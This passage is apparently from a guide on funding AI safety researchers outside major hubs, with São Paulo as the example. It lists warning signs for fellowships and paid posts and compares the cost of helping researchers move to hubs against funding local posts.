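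| Fellowship outside the hubs | All the fellows leave when it ends | Nobody has an extension or a local job offer a month before the end |
| Paid posts | Nobody senior checks the work | After a month, no experienced researcher has criticised the project plan |
| Paid posts | The money ends after a year | By month six, staff are applying for other jobs and nobody has asked for a renewal |
| Paid posts | The only applicants are people who couldn't leave | No finalist has had another offer or a strong reference |
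| Shared office | People use it for events but don't work there | Half the desks are empty on an ordinary Tuesday |
| Hub visit with a job to return to | The visitor stays, or the job disappears | The employer hasn't agreed a return date or a first project |
| Payment for returning | Teaching and administration replace research | The first term's timetable has no free days |
| Remote mentors | They lose interest | A draft goes unread for a month |

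One-year funding is an especially common problem. A researcher who starts a 12-month grant in January has to look for the next job by summer, just as the work is starting to make progress. Funding one person for two years, with a decision about renewal after 12 months, is usually better than funding two people for one year each.

It isn't always a problem if someone takes a post because they couldn't leave. Emeka can't get an American fellowship visa, but that doesn't reflect on his ability. The scientists who returned to China also had fewer options than those who refused, and still did well. An organiser should judge finalists by work samples, and worry only if the samples are poor.

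### Whether to help people move instead

A funder who wants to advance AI safety, wherever the work happens, may see little point in keeping researchers in São Paulo. A small grant for flights, visas and a deposit could start a career in a hub, where an employer would pay the salary, while a local post needs funding every month. Researchers in hubs also have better colleagues and more chance of influencing the companies that build AI.

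With $80,000, the funder could pay for ten moves at $8,000 each, or for one junior researcher in São Paulo for two years. Assume that half the movers would have gone anyway, the rest stay in hub jobs for three years, and a researcher in São Paulo gets 70% as much done as one in a hub.

| | Calculation | Extra years of hub-level research |
|---|---|---|
| Moves into jobs that would have stayed empty | 5 × 3 | 15 |
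| Moves into jobs that a slightly weaker candidate would have filled | 5 × 3 × 10% | 1.5 |
| Local post | 2 × 70% | 1.4 |

The value of helping a researcher move to a hub depends almost entirely on whether someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job there. Junior posts attract many good applicants, so helping one more junior person move adds little. Employers struggle to find senior people, so helping a senior person move is much more valuable. Unfortunately, senior people are also the ones whose departure hurts a small community most.

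The table also leaves out how returnees affect their colleagues. Fry and Ganguli (2023), in *Return on Returns*, studied African scientists who came home from the American AIDS programme. Colleagues in the same field at their institutions then published more, won more grants and contributed to more health policy documents. Clancy, in *Funding R&D in Developing Countries*, reports a cost of around $10,000 per additional publication, based on Fry and Ganguli's model. That is cheap, but the estimate applies to institutions that already had researchers who could learn from a returnee. A grant for moving can also be wasted if a consulate refuses the visa.

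The funder could reasonably do both. It should pay for moves by experienced people who have an offer and no one at home depending on them, and for junior posts in places where someone senior wants to stay. It shouldn't pay anyone to turn down a much better job abroad, since people who stay reluctantly will probably leave at the next opportunity. If Larissa had the $80,000 but no senior researcher in São Paulo, she should look for one before hiring anyone else.
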